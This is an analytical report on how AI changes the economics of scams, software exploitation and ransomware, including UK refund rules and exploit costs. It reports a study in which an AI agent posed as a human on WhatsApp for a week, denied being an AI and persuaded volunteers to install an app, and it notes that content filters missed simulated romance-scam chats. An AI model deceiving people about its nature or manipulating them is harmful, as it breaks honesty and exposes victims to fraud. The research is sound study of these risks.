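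A click is also a long way from a payment. Heiding and colleagues estimated profits by assuming that 2.35% of clicks would lead to a payment averaging $136. The 2.35% comes from ordinary online marketing, because they found no credible figure for fraud. With a click rate of 53.8%, each email then brings in

0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72

Each email costs about 14 cents, including a minute of a low-paid worker's time. At a profit of $1.58 an email, the attacker must contact about 10,000 people to recover the estimated $16,120 cost of developing such a tool. If the click rate is 10%, as in the German study, the number rises to about 90,000. The estimate leaves out any time the attacker spends turning a click into money, which is most of the work in an authorised payment scam.

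### A week of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues ran the closest test of that work. They told volunteers to expect a week of WhatsApp chats with two people, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It made small typing errors, waited before answering, went offline at night and denied being an AI. Both chat partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

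Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (about ten) installed the app the AI recommended and 18% (about four) installed the one the human recommended. They also reported trusting the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages. One volunteer called its company "almost addictive". Some became suspicious, but nearly all of them accepted the AI's excuses.

The trial shows that an AI agent could keep up a false identity for a week with people who did not know that one of their partners was an AI. It is much weaker evidence that AI is more persuasive than professional scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. They recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, which may have been more appealing. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, and installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings. Ten of the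 32 people who began the main study dropped out.

Talking to an AI does not always change what people do with money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 572 people were offered a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with a person, but neither conversation changed their decisions. An AI scammer posing as a person could still do better, because the participants knew whether they were talking to an AI and nobody was trying to cheat them.

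Scam compounds already use AI, though mainly to help their workers. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and had it draft a reply, improve the tone or translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish or French. A few compounds were testing whether one worker could handle more victims at once this way.

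None of the insiders described a scam that ran without people. They said AI still cost more than trafficked labour, though that may change as prices fall. Gangs also reserved the final stage for their most skilled staff, because one mistake there could waste weeks of work. In the Myanmar division, about 39 people, or 13% of the staff, handled this stage, management, laundering and technology. If AI brought in ten times as many trusting victims, the gang would need either more skilled staff or an AI it trusted to take the money.

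### Cloned voices and faces

Suspicious victims used to be able to check someone's identity by asking for a video call, but face-swapping software has made that a poor test. Gressel and colleagues found that scam compounds routinely used the software on short calls to "prove" that a false identity was real. Before that, some compounds had brought in a stand-in for such calls.

In the best-known corporate case, the British engineering company Arup lost about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in early 2024. According to Hong Kong police, an employee received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video conference in which the chief financial officer and the other colleagues were all fakes. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and learned of the fraud only after contacting head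 office.

One very large loss is little evidence of how common such fraud is. The FBI's figure of $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025 covers every kind of AI use that victims reported, so cloned voices and faces account for only part of it.

Arup lost the money partly because its procedures allowed the payments to go out before anyone had contacted head office separately. A call to the chief financial officer on a number the employee already had would have exposed the fraud, however good the fake faces were. A rule requiring such a call works only if staff follow it even when a senior colleague appears to be telling them to hurry.

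### Who has a reason to stop the payment

Moore argues that his experience reflects a general pattern, in which banks and payment companies control fraud well when they have to pay for it and poorly when the customer does. He sorted complaints to the FBI by who usually bears the loss. In 2023, victims reported losing $628 million to crimes such as card fraud and phishing, for which banks and other intermediaries usually pay. He gives a total of $11.5 billion for crimes where the victim usually bears the loss, such as investment scams and fake invoices, although the categories he lists add up to $9.7 billion. Reported losses to investment scams tripled between 2021 and 2023, to $4.6 billion.

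These figures exaggerate the contrast, because people whose bank refunds them have little reason to complain to the FBI. The FBI data contain only $174 million of card and cheque fraud for 2023, while the Federal Reserve's figures imply roughly $8 billion of debit-card fraud alone. The two groups of crimes also differ in other ways. Investment scams often use cryptocurrency, which no bank can recall, and fake invoices target companies with far more money than most individuals have.

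Moore's argument about who should pay does not depend on those totals. He thinks that for many scams the bank is the *least-cost avoider*, the legal term for the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. A company may pay the first fake invoice it receives, while its bank has seen thousands. He accepts that the case is weaker for a money-transfer service such as Western Union, which usually doesn't know what a payment is for.

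When customers send the money themselves, American law mostly leaves them with the loss. Regulation E normally requires the bank to refund a transfer that a scammer makes after talking a customer into revealing a password, because it treats the payment as unauthorised. It does not require a refund if the scammer persuades the customer to make the transfer, even though the conversation may be almost the same.

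### Britain's refund rule

Britain offers a better test of Moore's argument, because it changed who pays. Many large banks already refunded some victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of losses by value, while firms outside it refunded 17%. In October 2024, refunds became compulsory for individuals, very small businesses and charities tricked into sending money to another British account.

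The victim's bank must normally pay within five working days, up to £85,000 per claim, and can recover half from the bank that received the money. If a scammer obtains £5,000, each bank loses £2,500 unless they get some of the money back. If the scammer obtains £100,000, the banks must refund £85,000 between them, and the victim may lose the other £15,000.

The most important change was for the receiving bank, which had rarely paid anything before. It holds the money mule's account, so it is often best placed to spot the fraud.

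The bank may deduct up to £100 from a claim, and may refuse one if the customer ignored warnings or was otherwise grossly careless, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. Victims have 13 months to report the scam. The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and ordinary disputes with a seller over quality or delivery.

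Since October 2024, British banks have also been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have good reason to suspect fraud. This gives them time to contact the customer. Bank staff told Frontier Economics that specialist teams often have to talk a customer out of believing the scammer, which they call "breaking the spell".

Frontier Economics, a consultancy commissioned by the regulator that introduced the rule, found that the monthly value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million customers sent.

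UK Finance's figures show a rise in 2025 because it counts scams when banks close the claims, and many of the claims closed that year concerned scams from before the rule. Frontier Economics counted scams by payment date. To compare periods fairly, it included only scams that victims reported within six months, so its estimate is of little use for judging long investment scams.

The rule covered every bank at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. But the changes were largest where the incentive was strongest. The rate fell by between 52% and 94% at the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size, and by no more than 23% at the five that had received the least. Some of that difference may be chance, since firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, and some firms had weak controls that they would have had to fix regardless. However,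 one firm outside the old code told the evaluators that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls.

Some criminals seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on scam payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses on scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. The cryptocurrency losses were already rising before the rule took effect, so the rule probably explains only part of the increase.

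This shift affects whether the rule was worth its cost. Frontier Economics estimates that banks spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused all of the rise in payments abroad, and reduced late-reported scams by as much as other scams, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. These figures exclude the distress that victims avoided and any growth in scams that the rule prevented.

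Banks also refunded a larger share of all scam losses after the rule began, 65% compared with 54% before. In July, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reported a rate of 88%, or £316 million over 18 months, which is higher because it excludes claims that the rule does not cover. Refund rates at individual firms still ranged from 21% to 94% of losses, although differences in record-keeping account for some of that variation.

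### Whether refunds make people careless

Opponents of compulsory refunds argue that people who expect their money back will stop being careful. The same moral hazard made British banks careless about cash-machine fraud when their customers bore the losses.

The regulator sees no sign that customers have become significantly less careful. Banks rejected 3% of claims for lack of care over the first 18 months, and 2% in early 2026. These rates are weak evidence, because banks told Frontier Economics that it is hard to reject a claim on this ground even when they think the customer was careless. The rates also vary widely between firms, from none at some to more than a quarter of claims at one.

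The fall in losses is more reassuring. If customers had become much more careless, we might expect losses to rise, though better checks by the banks could hide a small increase in carelessness. The number of scam payments increased again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in scams involving smaller sums, such as payments for goods that never arrive. Carelessness seems most likely in these scams, since the buyer risks little.

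A simpler explanation is that most people did not know about the rule. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of it, and only half of scam victims sought a refund. The rule can't make people careless if they have never heard of it, so the objection may become stronger as awareness grows. False claims are a related risk. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam, but some banks suspect there are more false claims that they cannot prove.

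Even a well-informed customer has reasons to be careful, because the refund may be £100 short or the claim may fail. Many victims also suffer shame and anxiety that a refund doesn't remove, and victims of romance scams lose a relationship they believed was real.

### What cheap conversation changes

AI agents weaken protections that depended on scammers having limited labour. One scammer can now carry on thousands of conversations, in languages they don't speak. People who were safe because they took too long to persuade become worth targeting. Bad grammar, absurd stories and unfamiliar voices also become less useful as warning signs.

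Fear of arrest already gives people little protection from these scams. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting. Police can still raid a compound full of workers, but a gang that replaced most of those workers with software would be harder to find.

AI companies could refuse to generate these conversations, but that is difficult when most of the messages look innocent. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none of the filters detected any of them. One filter caught 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain open threats. In a romance scam, the AI may write only the friendly messages, while a person asks for the money in a separate chat. A filter that examined weeks of messages together might detect the pattern.

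Warnings in a banking app also become weaker, because a scammer's AI agent can coach the victim through each one as it appears. A call from the bank is harder for the scammer to handle, since a person who knows the scam can ask unexpected questions. The bank's specialists have time to call about only the most suspicious payments, while an AI could call about nearly all of them. But customers would then need a way to tell the bank's AI from a scammer's.

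Delaying a payment works best against scams that rely on urgency, such as fake calls from a boss or a grandchild in trouble. The delay gives the victim time to contact the real person, and an attacker cannot shorten it by working faster. It does much less against a scammer who has spent three months befriending the victim. A human scammer would have to neglect other victims to keep reassuring this one throughout a 72-hour hold, but an AI agent can do it at almost no cost.

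Checks on the account that receives the money are more robust, because persuading the victim doesn't change who owns it. British banks use a service called Confirmation of Payee to tell customers whether the name they typed matches the name on the account. This check is fairly weak on its own, because a scammer can invent a reason for a mismatch. The receiving bank's own monitoring is stronger, since it examines the account's activity and doesn't depend on what the scammer tells the victim. But it has to work quickly, because once a payment has gone, the victim's bank recovers on average only 16% of the money it has to refund.

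Making banks pay for scam losses gives them more reason to act as the losses grow. Scam losses over Faster Payments are £116 per £1 million sent, or just over 1p per £100. If AI raised them tenfold, they would reach about 12p per £100, still below the rate of American debit-card fraud. But banks earn a fee on each card payment and generally charge personal customers nothing for a transfer, so they would have to recover the cost elsewhere or hold up many more genuine payments.

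That incentive also applies only to payments the rule covers. Victims who send money abroad or to a cryptocurrency exchange have weaker protections, and AI that lowers the cost of conversation makes it easier for scammers to talk them through the extra steps. Social networks, phone operators and other companies through which scammers find victims don't contribute to the refunds. PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) proposes collecting yearly data on which platforms scammers use most. It schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027, but publishing the data would not require the platforms to contribute to refunds.

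These checks apply to payments, so they could not have helped John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, when attackers used a phishing message to steal his emails in 2016.

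## Why most known software flaws were never attacked

Attackers can also get into a computer without deceiving anyone, by using a flaw in its software. Such a flaw is a *vulnerability*, a working way to use it is an *exploit*, and the update that removes it is a *patch*. Researchers and software makers list the flaws they find in a public catalogue, under identifiers called CVEs. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* examined 237,687 entries and found signs of attack for only about 6%. For half of those, attacks were seen at no more than one organisation in 5,000, and for fewer than 5%, at more than a tenth of organisations.

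The best recent figure is lower still. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws newly known to be under attack in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number of flaws published in those six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

Cyentia's percentage covers attacks over many years, while Garrity's compares the number of newly exploited flaws in one half-year with the number of flaws published in the same period. Many of the 495 exploited flaws were older, and attackers may yet use the new ones. Garrity's percentage fell because the number of published flaws rose 45% on the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10%. Neither figure includes attacks that nobody noticed.

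### The work-averse attacker

Security planning often assumes that an attacker will try every flaw. Allodi and Massacci, in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), proposed instead that most attackers avoid unnecessary work. In their model, an exploit earns

(machines it works on × revenue per machine) − cost

A second exploit for the same program mostly works on machines that the attacker can already break into with the first. The attacker therefore gains only from the additional machines, and has to weigh that gain against the full cost of the new exploit.

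Suppose each machine is worth $1 to the attacker and a new exploit costs $20,000 to write. The old exploit works on 50,000 machines, and the new one would work on those and another 10,000. The new exploit would bring in only $10,000 more than the old one, so the attacker would lose $10,000 by writing it. Two years later, many users have upgraded and the old exploit works on only 20,000 machines. If a new exploit would still work on 60,000, it would bring in $40,000 more than the old one and be worth writing.

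Allodi and Massacci tested the model on attack records from more than a million computers that ran Symantec's security software. The records cover July 2009 to July 2012 and include attacks on 120 flaws in 48 programs. The great majority of attacks on any one version of a program used a single flaw. Attackers kept an exploit for about two years before replacing it on a large scale. They brought in new exploits as users upgraded, not whenever someone found a new flaw.

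The study left out flaws in Windows itself, and its model describes criminals who want to attack as many machines as possible. A spy agency that wants to enter one particular network may pay for an exploit it uses only once.

Prices in a Russian criminal market for attack tools support the idea that cost affects which flaws are attacked (Allodi 2018, *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*). Packages of exploits sold outright cost about $3,000 on average. An exploit priced twice as high as another had half the odds of appearing in widespread attacks. Sellers were also slow. Half of the exploits in those packages reached the market more than 75 days after the flaw became public, and half of those in rented kits took more than 294 days. Allodi studied only 55 exploits, all from this market, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

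### Skill, time and obscurity

Attackers had three reasons to leave most flaws alone. Few people could find serious flaws in well-tested software. Writing a reliable exploit took further expert work, during which users were installing the patch. Obscure software had too few users to be worth attacking.

The prices of the best exploits show how scarce the skill was. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* reports that one broker offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a way into iPhones that used flaws still unknown to Apple. Buyers pay such prices for a complete, reliable and exclusive attack, which is worth far more than a flaw alone.

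The longer an attacker takes to develop an exploit, the fewer unpatched machines remain. If half of the remaining unpatched machines receive the patch every 30 days, the share still unpatched after t days is 0.5 to the power of t/30. That share is 98% when an exploit is ready on day 1 and 50% when it is ready on day 30.

| Day the exploit is ready | Unpatched, if half are patched every 30 days | Unpatched, if half are patched every 7 days |
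|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 91% |
| 7 | 85% | 50% |
| 30 | 50% | 5% |
| 80 | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 120 | 6% | under 0.1% |

Faster patching makes little difference to how many machines are exposed on day 1, but it greatly reduces how long they stay exposed. Averaged over all machines, exposure from day 1 onwards lasts about 42 days with slower patching and about 9 days with faster patching.

Real patching is less regular than this, and some machines are never patched. That helps explain why 38% of the exploitation attempts in Cyentia's data used flaws that had been public for more than ten years.

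### Finding flaws with AI

In 2025, AI finding even one flaw in well-tested software was still remarkable. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, using only OpenAI's o3 model. By 2026, Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of the 2025 study of how AI changes the economics of attacks, had found several kernel flaws that an attacker could use from another computer, including one that had been there for 23 years. "I have never found one of these in my life before," Carlini told a conference, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026).

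Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Its more capable successor, Mythos Preview, later found 271 that Mozilla reported for Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security flaws from all sources.

In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run in which AI agents confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Each flaw would let someone who already had limited access to a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's usual prices for model access, or roughly $1,280 per flaw, as calculated in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026).

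That price includes a working exploit for each flaw. Hacking contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a similar exploit, according to the Russian site OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). The real gap is smaller, because $1,280 doesn't include the researchers' time. Most of the exploits also failed against stronger defences, and only 21 gained full control of a specially protected version of Linux that Google uses for one such contest. Human contestants had managed only 26 in the whole of 2026.

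AI used to be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In an Anthropic experiment, Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Mozilla had already patched these flaws, so the result matters most for people who are slow to update.

### When exploits become cheap

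If an exploit costs $1,280, the attacker in the earlier example has no reason to wait two years. The new exploit would bring in an extra $10,000 immediately, for a profit of $8,720.

The number of victims would rise much less than the number of exploits. The attacker could already break into 50,000 machines, so a second exploit would raise the total by only a fifth, and a third or fourth might add almost nothing. The share of flaws under attack could therefore grow a lot without a similar rise in losses.

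Selective patching protects people less when attackers have many exploits. When most attacks on a program used the same flaw, fixing that flaw removed most of the danger. An attacker with ten exploits can use whichever one still works, so the user has to fix all ten flaws.

Cheap exploits also weaken the protection that software gets from having few users. An exploit that costs $1,280 and works on a program with 500 users pays for itself if each user is worth more than $2.56 to the attacker. These figures are only illustrative, since a flaw in a small program could cost much less to find than one in the Linux kernel. The attacker also has to reach those users and make money from them, which is why Carlini and colleagues thought criminals would ignore little-used browser extensions in 2025.

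Attackers do use flaws in small programs when the machines running them are easy to reach, as with website software. Content management systems, which people use to build and run websites, accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws that Garrity counted in the first half of 2026. Many of these flaws were in plugins for WordPress, the most widely used of these systems.

### A thousand kernel fixes in a month

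Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, published a chart of the number of CVEs per release. For years the number was about 500. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) puts the count at roughly 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2, though other readers of the chart put the last figure closer to 1,500.

When asked whether these were flaws the developers had fixed or new ones they had introduced, Kroah-Hartman answered "Fixed", according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). The rise therefore mostly means that developers are finding and removing flaws that were already there, and doesn't mean that Linux has become less secure.

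The counts also overstate the danger, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE to almost any bug fix that might affect security, and many of those bugs are ones no attacker could use in practice.

Even so, users have to deal with all of these fixes. In July 2026 the kernel team published 432 CVEs in two days, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026). Jan Schaumann, chief information security architect at the internet company Akamai, argued that nobody could realistically review them all. He suggested updating every machine weekly as one alternative, but acknowledged that long testing procedures and contractual obligations would make this hard for large organisations. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, responded to the surge by moving to a two-week cycle for its stable updates (Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026)).

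### Whether attacks have risen too

In November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), linked these discoveries to tolerable losses. He said, "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," and warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months, because AI could now find and exploit "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long". Horne pointed out that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

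Officials added, however, that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. In the first half of the year, about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, much the same as in earlier periods, although far more flaws were public.

Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity concludes that the evidence so far doesn't justify the alarm about AI. But these are mostly flaws that defenders found and reported, often so that the software's makers could fix them before anyone else knew. Flaws that criminals find with AI would not appear in this group, because criminals have no reason to report them.

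Attackers have become faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. In the example where half of the unpatched machines are patched every 30 days, this drop would raise the share still unpatched when exploitation is first seen from 6% to 16%.

Mandiant, Google's security company, reports a much larger change. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before a patch was available.

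The average can be negative even if attackers take weeks to exploit most flaws. If they exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the average is minus seven days. Garrity's median is less sensitive to such extremes, and it measures time from a flaw's publication rather than from the patch. Garrity also found that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%.

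Exploitation had become more common before the surge in flaws discovered by AI. Verizon's yearly study found that attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of data breaches in the year to October 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that organisations were also patching more slowly. Their median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38%.

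According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers blamed the rise more on slow patching than on AI. Mandiant likewise judged that AI did not directly cause most breaches in 2025. Both findings are weak evidence about late 2026, when attackers could use much better models.

### Whether defenders can fix flaws fast enough

When flaws are easier to find, defenders can benefit more than attackers. A software maker that finds a flaw first can remove it for everyone, while an attacker's exploit loses its value as people install the patch. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that the main obstacle is now the work after discovery, which includes confirming that each reported flaw is real, writing a patch, checking that it breaks nothing else and releasing it.

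Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 reports at $10 each, and 100 of them describe real flaws. A developer who costs $100 an hour spends an hour checking each report and another five hours fixing each real flaw.

| | As described | If reports were free | If AI also removed the false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing reports | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Checking reports | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
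| Fixing flaws | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost per flaw fixed | $1,600 | $1,500 | $700 |

Making discovery free would save only $100 per flaw, while removing the false reports would save $900. (The last column leaves out the cost of the AI's own checks.) So it matters that OpenAI's agents tested each flaw and drafted a patch. A volunteer who maintains a free program can do much more with a tested patch than with a thousand unconfirmed warnings, though someone still has to review the patch.

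Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) were less hopeful. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, they expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, although a coordinated effort could eventually reverse that. One reason was that defenders were not yet widely using AI to sort and repair flaws. That is less true in 2026, at least for large projects such as Firefox and Linux.

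Installing patches remains a problem. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital may have to test an update with its medical equipment first, and some old devices no longer receive updates. For these systems, publishing a patch can increase the risk of attack, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. AI shortens the time they need to turn that information into an exploit.

OpenAI found that stronger models find more flaws, so software that its maker searched with last year's model may still contain flaws that an attacker can find with this year's.

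The NCSC believes that defenders will keep a "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but it warns that they will need investment and discipline to benefit. Its own trial of AI on government networks, planned to last four weeks, found hundreds of possible security problems. The agency had already told organisations in May to prepare for a wave of patches to address decades of neglected maintenance (NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026)).

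### The cost of hurrying

A faulty patch can do more harm than the flaw it removes, so organisations have good reason to test patches before installing them. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs $200,000. Installing it immediately costs $2,000 on average. Testing prevents the outage but leaves the flaw open for a week. If the chance of a $1 million break-in during that week is 0.1%, waiting costs $1,000 on average, so testing first is better. If AI raises that chance to 0.5%, waiting costs $5,000 on average, and installing the patch untested is better.

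The organisation's average loss therefore rises from $1,000 to $2,000, even if no attacker ever uses the flaw. The organisation also has to make this choice more often as the number of patches grows.

Faster patching is safer when an organisation can undo a bad update quickly or try each update on a few machines first. A one-day trial on 1% of machines would catch many faults and leave the other machines exposed for only one more day.

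### Why software makers seldom paid

A bank that refunds a stolen payment has a reason to prevent the next theft. Software makers have rarely had the same incentive, because their customers bear most of the losses a flaw causes. Licence agreements usually disclaim responsibility for these losses. Courts and legislators have also had trouble deciding how to treat software under laws written for physical goods.

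Competition has not solved the problem either. Buyers can compare prices and features but can't easily judge how secure a product is, so a company that spends more on security may get no commercial benefit. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that the industry knew how to build secure products but lacked sufficient commercial incentives to do so (quoted in Martin 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*).

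The Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) traces arguments over software liability back several decades. In the United States, proposals stalled over how careful software makers should have to be. All large programs contain flaws, so making companies pay for every one could ruin them, but requiring only reasonable care would mean defining what counts as reasonable.

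AI may make that definition easier. If a company can search its own code for serious flaws at about $1,280 each, it can argue less convincingly that finding them was impractical. That price also makes liability more alarming for companies whose old products contain hundreds of such flaws.

The European Union has gone furthest in holding companies responsible for insecure products. Its Cyber Resilience Act lets regulators fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main obligations apply from December 2027. The fines give companies a reason to improve their products but do not compensate victims.

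The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must adopt by December 2026, is meant to compensate people harmed by defective products. It extends *strict liability* to software, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company whose factory stops after a break-in cannot use the directive to recover lost sales.

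Britain has so far relied mainly on voluntary codes for software, though consumer smart devices must meet basic legal requirements. In its October 2026 budget, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. A year earlier, an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover had cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is proposing to treat software and AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Its consultation closes on 14 January 2027.

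The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, has lobbied against such rules, arguing that they would discourage innovation. The rules would also have a limited effect, because a software maker cannot force its customers to install patches. The NCSC says that even attackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have a patch.

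## Break-ins and ransomware at organisations

An attacker who gets in through an unpatched flaw usually controls only one machine, which seldom holds anything valuable. They still have to explore the network, obtain more passwords, reach the important servers, and copy or lock the files before anyone notices. Most crews have done this work by hand, which limits how many organisations they can attack.

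Coveware, a company that helps victims deal with extortionists, describes the cases it handled in the second quarter of 2026 in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). The attackers moved from one machine to others in 76% of the cases and copied data out in 76%. Coveware still calls these "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions. One group, Silent Ransom, phoned law-firm staff while posing as IT support, and some of its members walked into the firms' offices.

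Human crews can also fall ill. In January 2020, one stopped negotiating for several weeks, then said that a virus had sickened the whole team. Coveware took this for a bad excuse, but later decided that the crew, which it believed was Chinese, could well have caught COVID-19.

When attackers work slowly, defenders have more time to notice and respond. If a crew needs ten days and has a 20% chance of being noticed each day, it has an 11% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.8^10). An AI agent with the same daily chance of being noticed that finished within a day would have an 80% chance. To do as well against the agent, defenders would need an 89% chance of noticing it that day, and they would have to respond within hours.

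### Making the victim pay

Ransomware avoids most of the cash-out problem. The victim buys cryptocurrency and sends it to the criminals, so no bank can recall the payment and the criminals don't need a money mule to receive it. They still have to launder the money, but their main difficulty is persuading victims to pay.

Fewer ransomware victims now pay. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that victims paid about $820 million in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, according to The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. Over the same year, the number of victims that criminals claimed rose by about 50%.

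The fall in total ransom payments may disappear once the figures are revised. BeInCrypto reports that Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million, then raised it to $892 million, and that the 2025 total may also rise, to $900 million or more. The first estimate for 2025 was about 1% higher than the first estimate for 2024. Payments per claimed victim fell by about 33% measured against the first 2024 estimate, or 39% against the revised one, although criminals may exaggerate how many victims they have.

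Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid a ransom in 2025. Among Coveware's own clients, the share was 23% in the third quarter of that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*, and Coveware says it fell to a new low in the second quarter of 2026. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* attributes the decline to better incident response, closer scrutiny by regulators and international action against criminals. Criminals' mistakes also helped. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports that one type of ransomware had a weakness that let victims unlock their files for free.

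Victims who do pay ransoms are paying more. The median payment in Chainalysis's data rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Among Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026, the median payment was $150,000 and the average was almost $1.9 million. The average was so much higher mainly because of a few very large payments, especially from law firms that feared publication of their clients' secrets.

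### Paying for silence

Criminals who lock files can prove that their key works by letting the victim test it, but those who steal data can offer only a promise to delete it. When police took down the LockBit ransomware group in February 2024, they found it had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. In June 2026, thieves took customer records from the software company Klue, and somebody reportedly paid them to delete the data. Another criminal group turned out to have the victims' names and samples of it.

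Only 15% of Coveware's clients who faced data theft alone paid in that quarter. Payment rates fell even more steeply in mass thefts, where a single flaw in widely used file-transfer software exposed many companies at once. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid in three successive campaigns.

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share who paid | Payers, by multiplication |
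|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100–150 | nearly 20% | about 20–30 |
| MOVEit software | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | about 50–75 |
| Cleo software, 2024 | several hundred | none known | none known |

The MOVEit thieves reached about twenty times as many organisations as the thieves in the first campaign, but only two or three times as many paid. If AI agents multiplied the number of break-ins, the number of payers could again rise by much less, because a company whose data has already leaked twice has less reason to pay to keep it secret a third time.

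### What backups and insurance can absorb

A ransomware victim will consider paying for the decryption key only if the key would save more than it costs. Suppose a company would lose $900,000 rebuilding its systems from scratch, or $300,000 with the key, because it would still have to clean its network. The key is then worth up to $600,000. If the company could instead restore everything from backups for $200,000, it would have no reason to buy the key, but it would still lose the $200,000.

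Backups protect an organisation regardless of the attacker's skill, as long as the attacker cannot reach them. A faster intruder might destroy them before anyone disconnects them, so copies that nobody can alter from the ordinary network are safer. Backups also can't keep stolen data secret, which is one reason ransomware crews began stealing it (Collier and Clayton, 2022, *A “sophisticated attack”?*).

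Insurance covers part of the remaining loss by spreading it across many organisations. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay out $10 million a year, or $10,000 per client. If AI tripled the number of attacks, the cost would rise to $30,000 per client, which many companies could afford. The insurer would also have more reason to refuse clients without good backups.

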